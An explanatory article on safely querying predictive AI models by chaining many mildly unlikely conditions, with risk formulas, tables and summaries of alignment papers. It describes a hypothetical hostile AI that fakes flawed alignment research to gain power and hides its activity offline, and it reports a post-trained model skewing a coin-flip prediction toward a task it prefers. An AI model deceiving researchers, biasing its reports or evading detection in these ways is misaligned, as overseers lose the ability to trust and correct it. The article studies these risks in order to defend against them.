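# Chaining many mildly unlikely queries to a predictive AI

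## Why a single query to a predictor can safely ask for only so much

A predictor is an AI that outputs what it estimates is most likely to be observed next, given its observations so far, and has no goals of its own. The nearest real examples are large language models just after pre-training, the phase in which developers train them to continue text from the internet and other sources. People steer a predictor by giving it a condition, which is an observation to treat as real, such as the title page of a scientific paper, and the predictor outputs what would probably follow.

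Since 2022, a small group of AI safety researchers has asked whether powerful predictors could produce valuable research this way, especially on the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Less likely conditions can produce better work, but a condition that is too unlikely may produce something dangerous. Chaining is a proposed way to avoid this danger by making many queries, each with a condition that is only mildly unlikely, and combining the answers.

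### How a condition works

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the approach. It describes a predictor as a model of the world joined to a model of its "cameras", the processes that turn events into the data it receives. For a language model, the camera is the route from events to web pages to the text that developers collect for training. Given a condition, the predictor infers backwards to the states of the world that would most probably have produced it, then predicts forwards from those states. In the paper's example, if people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. A condition about a later date can therefore change what the predictor infers about an earlier one.

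The user can condition a predictor only on an observation, not on the fact behind it. If the observation is a newspaper report of a discovery, the predictor must still infer whether the discovery is real. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) points out that conditions sort outcomes by likelihood rather than optimality, so a request for a lot of paperclips yields somebody buying them from a store, not a machine whose goal is to make them. This is much of the appeal of predictors, but it also means they return ordinary work by default, because most work in the world is ordinary.

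Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a hard research problem. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model produced a statement that no single solution exists, followed by generalities. This was a sound prediction, because a paper with that title would probably not have contained a solution. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model produced text that claimed a full solution and began to outline one. These were single samples from a model that OpenAI had already trained beyond prediction, and the outline only claimed to solve the problem. Still, they illustrate how conditioning a model on a context where good work is more likely can produce work that at least looks better.

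*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) takes the idea close to its limit. In one of its example conditions, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000, spends 2% of GDP on alignment, and keeps this up for two thousand years. Researchers then publish a textbook, which machine proof checkers and independent experts spend a century confirming. The user asks for the textbook's contents. If the predictor attributes the book to those researchers, the user gets the results of two thousand years of work from one query. But this history is extremely improbable, and the predictor may assign a higher probability to a different history that fits the same observations.

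### The manipulative-AI explanation

As AI systems improve, a predictor asked for outstanding work becomes more likely to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans but by 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. They also report a small piece of direct evidence from an OpenAI model, which wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it with a line crediting "an AI writer". They acknowledge that OpenAI's later training may have biased the model towards that line, and crediting an AI is far from showing that the model was predicting an AI with harmful aims.

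The manipulative-AI explanation is the hypothesis, within the predictor's model of the world, that a hostile AI arranged for the query's condition to be observed. Suppose the condition is that a full solution to alignment appears within a year. Human researchers might have had an astonishing run of success, or a hostile AI might already exist and have published a subtly flawed "solution" that will give it power over whoever builds it. If the second history is more probable, the predictor will tend to output its best guess at that AI's text. People could read that text and act on it even if no such AI exists. The text could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write.

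*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) suggests that an AI that had taken over its own world might still fake research, because it might suspect it was in a simulation or want influence in worlds where it did not exist but where people consult predictors. Faking some research would take little effort. This is the most speculative step in the argument. The work also assumes, as a deliberate worst case, that one manipulative answer is enough for disaster, and Hubinger and colleagues assume much the same. The agreement between the two works is weaker support than it would otherwise be, since Evan Hubinger ("evhub") contributed to both.

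In the comments under Jermyn's first post, one reader argued that if a future gets very little of its probability from the present world, it will tend to get more from other pasts, including ones where a hidden AI is in charge. Someone replied by asking why an AI staging odd events should be more likely than humans simply doing something odd. Neither side can settle this in general, because the answer depends on how unlikely the human explanation is and how likely the hidden AI was to begin with.

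### The plausibility floor

Both quantities have a symbol here. The plausibility of a condition, x, is the probability, by the predictor's own lights, that the condition would come about without a manipulative AI. The prior odds, a, are the odds the predictor gives the manipulative-AI explanation before any condition applies. Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observation. Without a manipulative AI that probability is x. With one, james.lucassen and evhub assume, it is about 1, because the AI sees to it that the condition holds. Hence:

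new odds = a × (1 / x) = a / x

If the prior odds that the answer comes from a manipulative AI are 1 to 1,000 (a figure invented for illustration), a condition with a plausibility of one in ten raises them to 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. At a plausibility of one in 1,000 the odds are even, and at one in 100,000 they are 100 to 1 in favour of manipulation. One question that james.lucassen and evhub leave open is whether anyone could safely test a real predictor for its value of *a*.

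The plausibility floor is the level at which the manipulative-AI explanation becomes as likely as the innocent one, which happens when a / x = 1, or x = a. Hubinger and colleagues state the same limit using probabilities, which are nearly equal to odds when small. They say the user should expect a malign author behind any condition less probable than the predictor's baseline probability that a malign superintelligence already exists.

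A condition just above the floor is not safe, because the user has only about an even chance of a safe result. james.lucassen and evhub propose a higher limit that depends on the user's alternatives. If another plan has odds s of success, no condition with a plausibility below a × s is worth using, because that one query would carry more risk than the whole alternative. With a at 1 to 1,000 and an alternative at 9 to 1 in favour, the limit is nine in 1,000, well above the floor. This is the lowest plausibility that could ever make sense, and they advise staying far above it without extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

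The user could try to lower the floor by adding conditions that make AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues think this helps against an AI that somebody might build later. It does nothing about one that already exists and can fake reports of the disaster. Whether a condition falls below the floor also depends on the predictor's probabilities, not the user's. A predictor that understands international politics very well might give nuclear war a far lower probability than its users do, so a condition they thought tolerable could in fact be below the floor. Asking about the distant future adds a separate risk. Jermyn notes in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) that a predicted future fifty years away has a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI even if the user asks for nothing unusual.

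A demanding query may be less dangerous than it appears, because an observation's plausibility depends on every innocent explanation for it, including those the user never thought of. Given extraordinarily good alignment research, a predictor might infer a world in which the field is more advanced, and Hubinger and colleagues allow that this could limit how strange its inferences become. It might also infer that the condition is a joke, or a prompt that somebody made up to get an answer. Either inference would spoil the answer without endangering anyone.

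The weakest assumption is that the hostile AI can foresee and meet whatever condition the user picks. If it has to guess and succeeds with probability p, the new odds are ap / x and the floor drops from a to ap. An AI that guessed right one time in ten would lower the floor in the example from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. In the discussion under the post by james.lucassen and evhub, Jermyn proposed making the AI guess by drawing the condition at random from ten equally useful ones.

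Lucassen replied with a small calculation. A user draws at random from four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a plausibility of one in eight. The hostile AI matches the drawn condition with probability one in four, so the odds of manipulation double. If the user instead asks for a world in which any one of the four holds, that condition has a plausibility of one half, and the odds also double. Randomising therefore has no advantage over making a less specific request. Jermyn accepted the point, though Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomising. The remaining practical advice is to use the least specific condition that is enough for the task.

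### From the typical human to the best conceivable group

Hubinger and colleagues start from the pessimistic view that it is unsafe to request anything better than a human would be likely to produce. By carefully choosing the conditions given to the predictor, they hope to extend the safe range from what a median human could do to what they call "max human", meaning any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, say five years. A model trained only to imitate particular people would not be expected to exceed them, but a predictor might, because it can predict people who could exist but don't.

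Beyond that range the method fails. If no conceivable group of humans could have produced the work, the chance that it was made without an AI is almost zero, so the predictor will attribute it to one. That AI might be friendly, and the user could add conditions that make this more likely, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because it requires a good idea of how to build a friendly AI, which is what the user is trying to find out. They hoped, more modestly, that the first models powerful enough to transform society would have abilities within the human range and could help researchers align later models.

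They also advise asking for no more than the model can do. Asking a mediocre predictor for a masterpiece lowers x, and so raises a / x, without improving the output. They suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring how the output improves down the list, and stopping where it stops improving. By that standard, "a full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad request until a model could write one.

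### How well the picture fits current models

Today's deployed models are heavily trained beyond prediction, so this analysis applies to them only partly. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that most of the computation went into pre-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers have since moved to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and got eighteen months of gains from the training that followed.

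It is still unclear whether such training destroys the predictor or merely conditions it. Developers often penalize the model for straying from the pre-trained model's distribution of outputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training with this penalty can be understood as moving probability around within the original distribution, which is roughly what conditioning does. But Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, judge the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

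In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote prompts in which a coin flip decides between a task that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, then had the model complete the user's report of how the coin landed. A pure predictor should give heads and tails about equal probability, and across fifty variants the pre-trained version typically put the chance near 50%. The finished model clearly favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, in one case giving 88% to heads and 1% to tails. However, they also found that outside the chat format, finished models mostly continue text much as pre-trained ones do.

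The argument about a and x therefore applies most directly to pre-trained models, or to a future system built as a predictor and kept that way. It applies to current assistants only by analogy, and it is uncertain how strong the analogy is. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if further training has produced an agent with its own aims, there is no reason to think that carefully chosen conditions will restrain it.

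The argument relies on backward inference, a conceptual model of what a good predictor does, but in practice even a pure predictor may follow that model only loosely. A sceptical commenter on Jermyn's first post pointed out that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds, and asked why a language model should simulate worlds at all.

### Many small requests in place of one large one

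If the floor limits what one query can ask for, the obvious response is to make more queries that each ask for less. Jermyn's follow-up post describes a set of such requests. The user asks for the next five years of alignment research as it would unfold anyway, then for the same five years with researchers spending more time on the most important parts of the problem, and then for what those researchers wish they had done instead. None of these outcomes is very unlikely, and the user can run many queries of each kind and combine the results. A chain is a set of queries whose answers the user combines into one result.

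Queries can be chained in parallel, where no query contains another's answer, or in series, where a later query includes an earlier answer as a condition. In a serial chain, for example, the user obtains five years of research, makes it a condition that this research exists today, and asks for five years more. Jermyn expects parallel queries to work well for broad problems, which divide into many parts that people can work on side by side. Serial queries would be far more valuable for deep problems, which need a long run of thought in which each step builds on the last. Each additional query of either kind is another chance of getting a manipulative answer, and an answer fed back as a condition can be much less plausible than anything the user would have dared to ask for at the start.

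## Deciding whether to split one request into several

Splitting a request into smaller queries makes each query's condition more plausible, so a manipulative answer to any one of them is less likely. But it also creates more chances for a manipulative answer, and a single one could be enough for disaster. james.lucassen and evhub built a simple mathematical model to work out which effect is larger. There is no known test of it on a real predictor.

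### When two queries are safer than one

Suppose a plan has two steps, and the user wants the research that would exist if both went well. Let n be the probability that a query with no condition would get an answer free of manipulation, so the prior odds are a = (1 − n) / n. Let x₁ and x₂ be the plausibilities of the two steps. If the steps are independent, the condition that both go well has a plausibility of x₁x₂.

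Two histories could explain that joint condition. In the innocent one, which has probability n·x₁x₂, there is no hostile AI and both steps went well anyway. In the other, which has probability 1 − n, a hostile AI made sure that the condition held. The chance that the joint query is safe is the innocent share of the total:

joint query safe = n·x₁x₂ / (n·x₁x₂ + 1 − n)

If the user asks about each step separately, both answers have to be safe, so the two chances multiply:

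both separate queries safe = [n·x₁ / (n·x₁ + 1 − n)] × [n·x₂ / (n·x₂ + 1 − n)]

Splitting wins when the second expression is larger. Cancelling the common factor n·x₁x₂ from the numerators and cross-multiplying gives:

n(n·x₁x₂ + 1 − n) > (n·x₁ + 1 − n)(n·x₂ + 1 − n)

Multiplied out, both sides contain n²·x₁x₂, which cancels. Every remaining term contains 1 − n, so dividing by it leaves:

n > n(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − n

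which rearranges to:

n(2 − x₁ − x₂) > 1

Dividing by n gives x₁ + x₂ < 1 − a. When the prior odds are small, splitting is safer if the two plausibilities add up to less than about one. For example, it is safer to split two steps at 0.3 each but to combine two at 0.8. If n is one half or less, splitting is never safer, because the bracket cannot exceed 2.

While risks are small, the joint query has a risk of about a / (x₁x₂), and the separate queries have a total risk of about a / x₁ + a / x₂, which is the joint risk multiplied by x₁ + x₂. With two steps at 0.3, splitting therefore cuts the risk to about 60% of what it was.

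james.lucassen and evhub use the example of an easy step with a plausibility of 0.9 and a hard step with 0.1. These add up to exactly one, so the rule becomes n > 1, which is impossible, and splitting never wins. It doesn't lose by much, though. If n is 0.99, the joint query is safe 89.9% of the time and the two separate queries are both safe 89.8% of the time.

The user could also ask the predictor for one step and do the other in the real world. With the same figures, asking for the hard step and doing the easy one succeeds 81.7% of the time. Asking for the easy step and doing the hard one succeeds 9.9% of the time, and doing both in the real world succeeds 9% of the time. The joint query always beats the two mixed plans, which james.lucassen and evhub find slightly strange. However, the comparison makes the predictor look better than it is, because the model assumes that a safe answer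 always leads to success.

By the same algebra, asking for a plan's results is better than carrying it out when n(2 − c) > 1, where c is the probability that the whole plan works in the real world. So asking is never better if the predictor already assigns manipulation a 50% probability, and carrying out the plan is usually better if it is nearly certain to work.

### Six unlikely stages

Splitting matters much more when every step is unlikely. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that a task has six stages, each with a plausibility of 0.1, and that the predictor has prior odds of one in a million. If the user asks for everything at once, the condition has a plausibility of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This equals the plausibility floor, so the risk of a manipulative answer is one half. If the user asks six separate questions, each has odds of manipulation of one in 100,000, and the total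 risk is about 6 in 100,000.

The user could also group the stages:

| Grouping | Plausibility of each condition | Risk of at least one manipulative answer |
|---|---|---|
| One query with six stages | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Two queries with three stages each | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Three queries with two stages each | 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| Six queries with one stage each | 1 in 10 | 0.006% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first split, which reduces the risk by a factor of 250, so splitting is still useful when a task divides naturally into two or three parts but not into six.

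The rule for two steps also applies to any two parts of a longer chain, so the user can apply it to decide when to stop splitting. Any two plausibilities that multiply to a quarter or more add up to at least one, so a condition with a plausibility of a quarter or more is never worth splitting into independent parts. In the example, the user could split each of the six stages into two conditions with a plausibility of about 0.32 each, which would lower the total risk from 6 to about 4 in 100,000. Any further splitting would raise it.

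For milder stages, it may be best to split the request into a few queries, each covering several stages. With six stages that each have probability 0.7, the risk is about 8.5a for one joint query, 8.6a for six separate queries, and 5.8a for two queries of three stages each.

### What the calculation assumes

Unlike the stages in the example, those of a real research project often aren't independent. If the field had far more money, for instance, several stages might all go well, making the joint condition much more plausible than one in a million. james.lucassen and evhub note that the joint query then gets better or worse depending on the joint probability.

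Strong enough dependence between the stages would reverse this result. Six queries at 0.1 have a total risk of 60 times a, so splitting is safer as long as the joint condition has a plausibility below one in sixty. Suppose the first stage has a plausibility of 0.1, but once it has gone well each of the others has a 90% chance. The joint plausibility is then about one in seventeen, and the single query is safer by a factor of three and a half. This example assumes very strong dependence, though. Independent stages would have a joint plausibility of one in a million, far below one in sixty, so splitting can still be safer when the stages overlap a good deal.

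The separate queries must also share no context. If the second query includes the news that the first stage succeeded, its condition has to account for both stages, and much of the benefit of splitting disappears. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* warns more strongly about research carried back from the future, because its sudden appearance today would almost certainly mean that a powerful AI was involved.

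The six answers together also have to provide what the single answer would have. The user has to fit the stages of a split query together, which the predicted researchers would do in a joint one. Some stages may not produce anything that fits, because a predictor returns only text. james.lucassen and evhub cite a policy victory and a researcher's unwritten skill as examples. The user would have to turn these into something like an instruction manual or a long interview.

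Finally, the formulas leave out the separate risk that a hostile AI arises during the predicted period. An AI that appears only after the condition is met didn't help bring it about, so the condition doesn't make that AI more likely, but its probability still adds to the total. Suppose each query had an extra one in 1,000 chance of this, however many stages it covered. Six queries would then have a total risk of about 0.6%, a hundred times the figure in the table, and the safest grouping would be three queries with two stages each, at about 0.33%. For this reason, james.lucassen and evhub suggest getting as much work as possible out of each query before the chance of a new hostile AI starts to rise.

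### Does every extra query add risk?

If each of k separate queries independently has a probability p of returning a manipulative answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about kp when kp is small. When p is one in 100,000, the risk is about 1% for 1,000 queries and 63% for 100,000.

But the user's uncertainty differs from the predictor's, because the predictor answers from its own beliefs about the world, which the user doesn't know exactly. Suppose the predictor is already certain whether a manipulative AI is present, and the user thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that it believes one is. Then either all of its answers are manipulative or none are, so a thousand queries carry the same one in 100,000 risk as a single query.

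Reality could lie anywhere between these cases. The table below compares three situations in which the user's risk from one query is 1%:

| What lies behind the 1% | 1 query | 6 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor itself gives manipulation a 1% chance | 1% | 5.9% | 63% |
| There is a 10% chance that the predictor gives manipulation a 10% chance; otherwise it rules it out | 1% | 4.7% | 10% |
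| There is a 1% chance that the predictor is certain of manipulation; otherwise it rules it out | 1% | 1% | 1% |

james.lucassen and evhub expect a good predictor to be much less uncertain about the world than people are, which would put users nearer the bottom row. However, they point out that a hostile AI could work against this. The predictor sees the world only through the internet, so an AI that kept its activities offline would leave the predictor less sure whether it existed. This need not change the average probability of manipulation, so hiding would cost the AI nothing in that respect. It would make the answers less correlated, which moves the user up the table.

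An AI would have to interfere with the world to bring a query's condition about while otherwise staying out of sight, and how far it could do this is an open question. Mild conditions may be easier to bring about unnoticed than extreme ones. If so, the queries in a chain could be closer to independent than a set of extreme requests.

The total risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, whatever the correlation. So if the estimate for each query is right, the risk in the six-stage example is at most 6 in 100,000. Correlation can also change the decision to split. With steps at 0.9 and 0.1, splitting and not splitting were almost equally risky when the draws were independent, so even a little correlation would make splitting safer.

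### Asking for less detail

A user could pick a condition at random from a long list so that the hostile AI has to guess which one. In the discussion under the post by james.lucassen and evhub, Jermyn gave the example of a thousand weather patterns, any of which would push politics in a useful direction. Lucassen objected that this is no better than a single request that accepts any of the patterns, and his objection holds for any number of equally plausible, mutually exclusive conditions. With k such conditions, each of plausibility x, the AI matches the user's pick with probability 1/k, so the odds of manipulation become a × (1/k) / x, or a / (kx). That single request has a plausibility of kx, which gives the same odds. The conditions have to be mutually exclusive because the AI could otherwise arrange for several to hold at once.

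Lucassen also described a case where picking a condition at random seems to carry no penalty. The user picks from four conditions, each with a plausibility of one quarter. The AI matches the pick one time in four, as often as the condition would come about anyway, so the odds don't change. But the four conditions cover every possible outcome, so the user would have got one of the four useful worlds without setting any condition. Lucassen explained that setting a condition is a way of searching for a lucky outcome, and that the penalty depends on how narrow the search is. Random choice may still help in some more complicated cases, such as when the user can't express the broader condition in a document.

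In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn had already advised specifying as little as possible, but for a different purpose. He wanted to offer a predicted AI a tempting chance to betray people and see whether it took it. In an early version of the scenario, all of humanity promised to hand over control to any superhuman AI, which the AI might find suspicious. In a later version, only the leaders of one country made the promise. The last version stated only that opportunities of this kind exist, and the predictor would fill in the most probable details.

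Vaguer conditions can reduce the risk of a joint query even more than the risk of a chain. If the user in the six-stage example could loosen every condition, raising its plausibility from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk of the six separate queries would halve to 3 in 100,000, while the risk of the joint query would fall from 50% to about 1.5%. It makes sense to loosen the conditions before deciding whether to split.

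james.lucassen and evhub recommend being specific when planning and general when asking. A user might imagine exactly how a research group could come to work on a better idea, in order to judge how likely that is, but ask only for a world where the group did so. They also suggest using hindsight. If researchers chose the wrong approach largely by accident, a world where they chose the right one may be quite plausible.

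### Estimating x and a

To check these figures for a real chain, a reviewer has to estimate both x and a. One way to estimate x is to list the separate ways the condition could arise innocently and add up their probabilities. The list will miss some, so the estimate tends to be too low, which is the safer error. But this method uses the reviewer's probabilities, when the predictor's are the ones that matter.

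For a condition about the future, the reviewer could measure x more directly by running the predictor forward 100 times without imposing the condition and counting how often it occurs anyway. If x is 0.1, it should occur about ten times, give or take three. Measuring a one-in-a-million condition this way would take millions of runs. This is another reason to split a request, because a reviewer can check the mildly unlikely conditions in a chain.

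The check has its own risk. At prior odds of one in a million, reading 100 answers for each of six stages carries a risk of about 6 in 10,000 if the draws are independent, which is ten times the risk of the chain itself. Software should do the counting so that nobody has to read the answers.

The prior odds are much harder to measure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, consider plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They also say that methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output often find none and return an estimate of zero. Using zero for the prior odds would wrongly make every condition look safe.

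In the paper's experiments on language models with one, two and four layers, its new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Underestimates of *a* should be treated as worse, because overestimating it might lead the user to abandon a useful query, but underestimating it could lead to disaster.

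*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how accurate such estimates can be. Its method alters a copy of the model so that it produces the rare event more often, then corrects the count for the change. The method was tested on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. In the six-stage example, an error of that size in *a* would raise the risk of the six queries from 0.006% to about 0.1%.

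A program could recognise these events in the text. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a text is the predictor's guess at what a hostile AI would write, and such a text would probably look like good research. The method would also involve making a copy of the predictor that often produces such texts, which could itself be dangerous.

Forecasting from smaller tests may be easier. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely individual queries were to produce a bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A reviewer might use the same approach for a long chain, whose risk also comes mostly from its worst queries, but would again need a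 way to recognise manipulation.

Without a measurement, the reviewer has to judge what information the predictor has. james.lucassen and evhub note that if the real world contains no hostile AI, a predictor with very good information may assign this a higher probability than its users do, so a could be lower than they fear. Developers might also lower it by removing training data that makes a hostile AI seem likely, but this would make the predictor less capable.

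### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of 100

Given how uncertain these estimates are, it is worth checking how the six-stage example changes if the truth is 100 times worse than the reviewer thought:

| What the reviewer got wrong | Risk of one joint query | Risk of six separate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.006% |
| a is 100 times higher | 99% | 0.6% |
| One stage is 100 times less plausible | 99% | 0.1% |
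| All six stages are 100 times less plausible | Nearly 100% | 0.6% |
| a is 100 times higher and all six stages are 100 times less plausible | Nearly 100% | 44% |

The chain's risk stays low under any one of these errors. Even if a were 100 times lower than the reviewer thought, the joint query would have a 1% risk, compared with the chain's 0.6% when a is 100 times higher. But large errors in both estimates would make the chain unsafe. Adding more queries would not average the errors out, because every query depends on the same a, and a reviewer who is too optimistic about one stage is likely to be too optimistic about the others.

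Whether a 0.6% risk of manipulation is acceptable depends on the chance of success without the chain. In a toy example from james.lucassen and evhub, people are on course to solve alignment in 35 years and to build human-level AI in 25, with a standard deviation of five years on each. If the two dates are independent, the chance that alignment is solved first is about 8%. A chain that saved ten years of alignment research would raise that chance to 50%, and a 0.6% risk of manipulation would barely reduce it. Even a 44% risk would leave a 28% chance of success, still better than 8%. A user whose current plan had a 90% chance of working would have no reason to accept a risk close to 44%.

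## Dividing the task so that the parts add up to more than one query could give

The case for splitting a request depends on the separate answers together containing what one ambitious answer would. This is nearly true for some problems, but for others no number of separate answers would be enough, because the work has to happen in order and each answer covers only the beginning.

### Broad problems and deep ones

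The parallel scheme starts from Jermyn's three requests, which are for ordinary research, directed research and the researchers' regrets. For ordinary research, the user could ask what the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, will contain in five years, or sooner if five years seems too risky. The user might disagree with the regrets, but they could reveal a research programme's weaknesses before real researchers spend five years on it.

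These requests affect one another only through the user's judgement. If the predicted researchers in several answers regret neglecting the same question, the user can direct the next batch of queries towards it. The queries are still parallel, and their only premise is that some researchers took up a particular question, which happens all the time.

Hubinger and colleagues propose much the same arrangement. Keeping each query to a short period limits how much research it can return, so they suggest giving different parts of the problem to many queries at once. The user could get help with dividing the problem by conditioning a query on somebody having published a promising way to divide up alignment research, which is far more plausible than somebody having solved alignment.

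Suppose a field has 200 researchers and the user runs a thousand queries, each covering five years of their work. The answers would represent a million researcher-years, but no idea in them would build on more than five years of new results. That is enough if the problem can be split into a thousand questions, each of which a team could answer within five years. But if the problem requires four discoveries that each take five years and depend on the one before, every answer might contain the first discovery and none would contain the fourth.

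Most real problems combine work that can be done in parallel with steps that depend on earlier ones. The total amount of work determines how many queries the user needs, and the longest sequence of dependent steps determines how much time each query has to cover. The user also needs to direct the predicted researchers to different parts of the problem, because they all start from the same place and many would otherwise repeat the same work.

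For a deep problem, the user could ask about a longer period, but a longer period is more likely to contain a hostile AI. Jermyn suggests instead adding conditions that delay powerful AI. For example, the United States might ban the export of designs for AI chips. Most of these chips are designed there and manufactured abroad, so it would take a few years to build new factories to replace the foreign ones. Jermyn considers this a mild condition, given the country's history of protectionism.

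A religion that valued only the products of human work might delay AI for much longer, if it became influential enough. Jermyn warns that the predictor might treat a series of unlikely and related changes in human values as evidence that an AI is manipulating society, so the user should establish the shorter delay before exploring the larger changes. Jermyn does not claim to know whether alignment is broad enough to make such measures unnecessary.

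### Question trees

The parallel scheme is a special case of factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions that people or machines can answer separately. Much of the work on factored cognition comes from capability amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2016. In his proposal, a person has to answer a question within a time limit and may consult a question-answering system, A, as often as they like. The person and A together form a new system, A⁺, which should be better than A alone.

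In Christiano's example, the question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A doesn't know, so the person asks it three easier questions:

| Smaller question | A's answer |
|---|---|
| How do you measure solubility? | By how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water |
| How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? | 360 grams |
| How much table sugar dissolves in a litre of water? | 2 kilograms |

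Dividing 2,000 by 360 gives about 5.6, so the person answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. If A hadn't known the figure for salt, a helper could have split that question again, into how much salt and how much water a litre of saturated brine contains. The answers are about 317 grams and 880 grams, and 317 divided by 0.88 is 360. The questions would then form a tree, with the original question at the top and answers passing upwards from the bottom.

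If every helper in the tree splits a question in two, ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 questions at the bottom, and twenty levels produce more than a million. Christiano also proposed that developers train a new system to give the answers that A⁺ gives, let a person consult the new system, and keep repeating the procedure.

Christiano asked which abilities this process could never reach, however often people repeated it. One of his test cases is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using people who each work for a single day and have never encountered calculus. The obvious methods need at least one person who understands the theory, and there may be no set of messages that could teach it to anyone in a day. The group would then have to write correctly about a theory that none of its members understood. He considered this a hard problem and didn't claim to have solved it.

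Amplification tries to make a weak but trusted system more capable, while chaining starts with a capable predictor and tries to keep each request modest enough to trust. Both rely on the parts adding up to a good answer, and both leave open whether the combined result is harmless when each part is.

The main difference is that in a tree with several levels, a helper in the middle receives answers from the helpers below it. If that helper is a predicted researcher, those answers become part of the condition and make that condition much less plausible. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this rules out most forms of factored cognition for predictors.

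This leaves a tree with one level of splitting and the real user at the top. The restriction is strictest for surprising answers. Telling a predicted chemist that 360 grams of salt dissolve in a litre of water would do no harm, since anyone could have looked it up.

Another problem with repeated amplification is that it trains the model on AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this makes the model more likely to attribute the documents it predicts to an AI, possibly a hostile one. They think some versions might avoid this, but they are pessimistic overall.

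Predictors have an advantage in another respect. Christiano's helpers work for a day at most, but one query can cover several years of work by a whole research community, whose members can know the overall problem. The pieces are much larger, so the work has to be divided in fewer places.

### What written steps add

A mathematical theory describes how much many small steps can achieve, although it covers steps within one text rather than separate queries. Language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A transformer therefore does about the same number of operations in sequence for every token, however hard the question. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought, each step can build on the earlier ones.

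Imagine following five cups through a long series of swaps. Somebody who notes the order of the cups after each swap never has to do anything difficult. Somebody who has to name the final order at once, after a fixed number of mental operations, will fail if the series is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n:

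| Steps before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most, problems that a computer could solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

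The number of steps matters, for example, in deciding whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a number of steps proportional to n² is enough to solve this problem, but log n steps are not. The negative results depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class that contains the cup problem.

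The positive results come from showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. At each step, the transformer has to find what the machine last wrote at a given place on its tape. This is hard because a transformer often combines earlier tokens by averaging them. The place numbered 3 might appear as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth, so the two values don't match.

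Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to put x/i and 1/i into the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scale it to length one, which removes the i. For two places q and k, the inner product of the scaled vectors is:

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 only when q = k. The transformer can therefore look up an earlier note by its place number and use its own text as memory.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer that stores numbers with very low precision can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining permutations or squaring a number repeatedly, and it helped models with few layers the most. These experiments matter because the proof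 shows only that suitable settings of the network exist, not that training would find them.

Later work suggests that a short series of steps may add even less than Merrill and Sabharwal's limit allowed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists results showing that, with the usual type of attention, a transformer that takes about log n steps is still in TC⁰, the same class as one that takes no steps.

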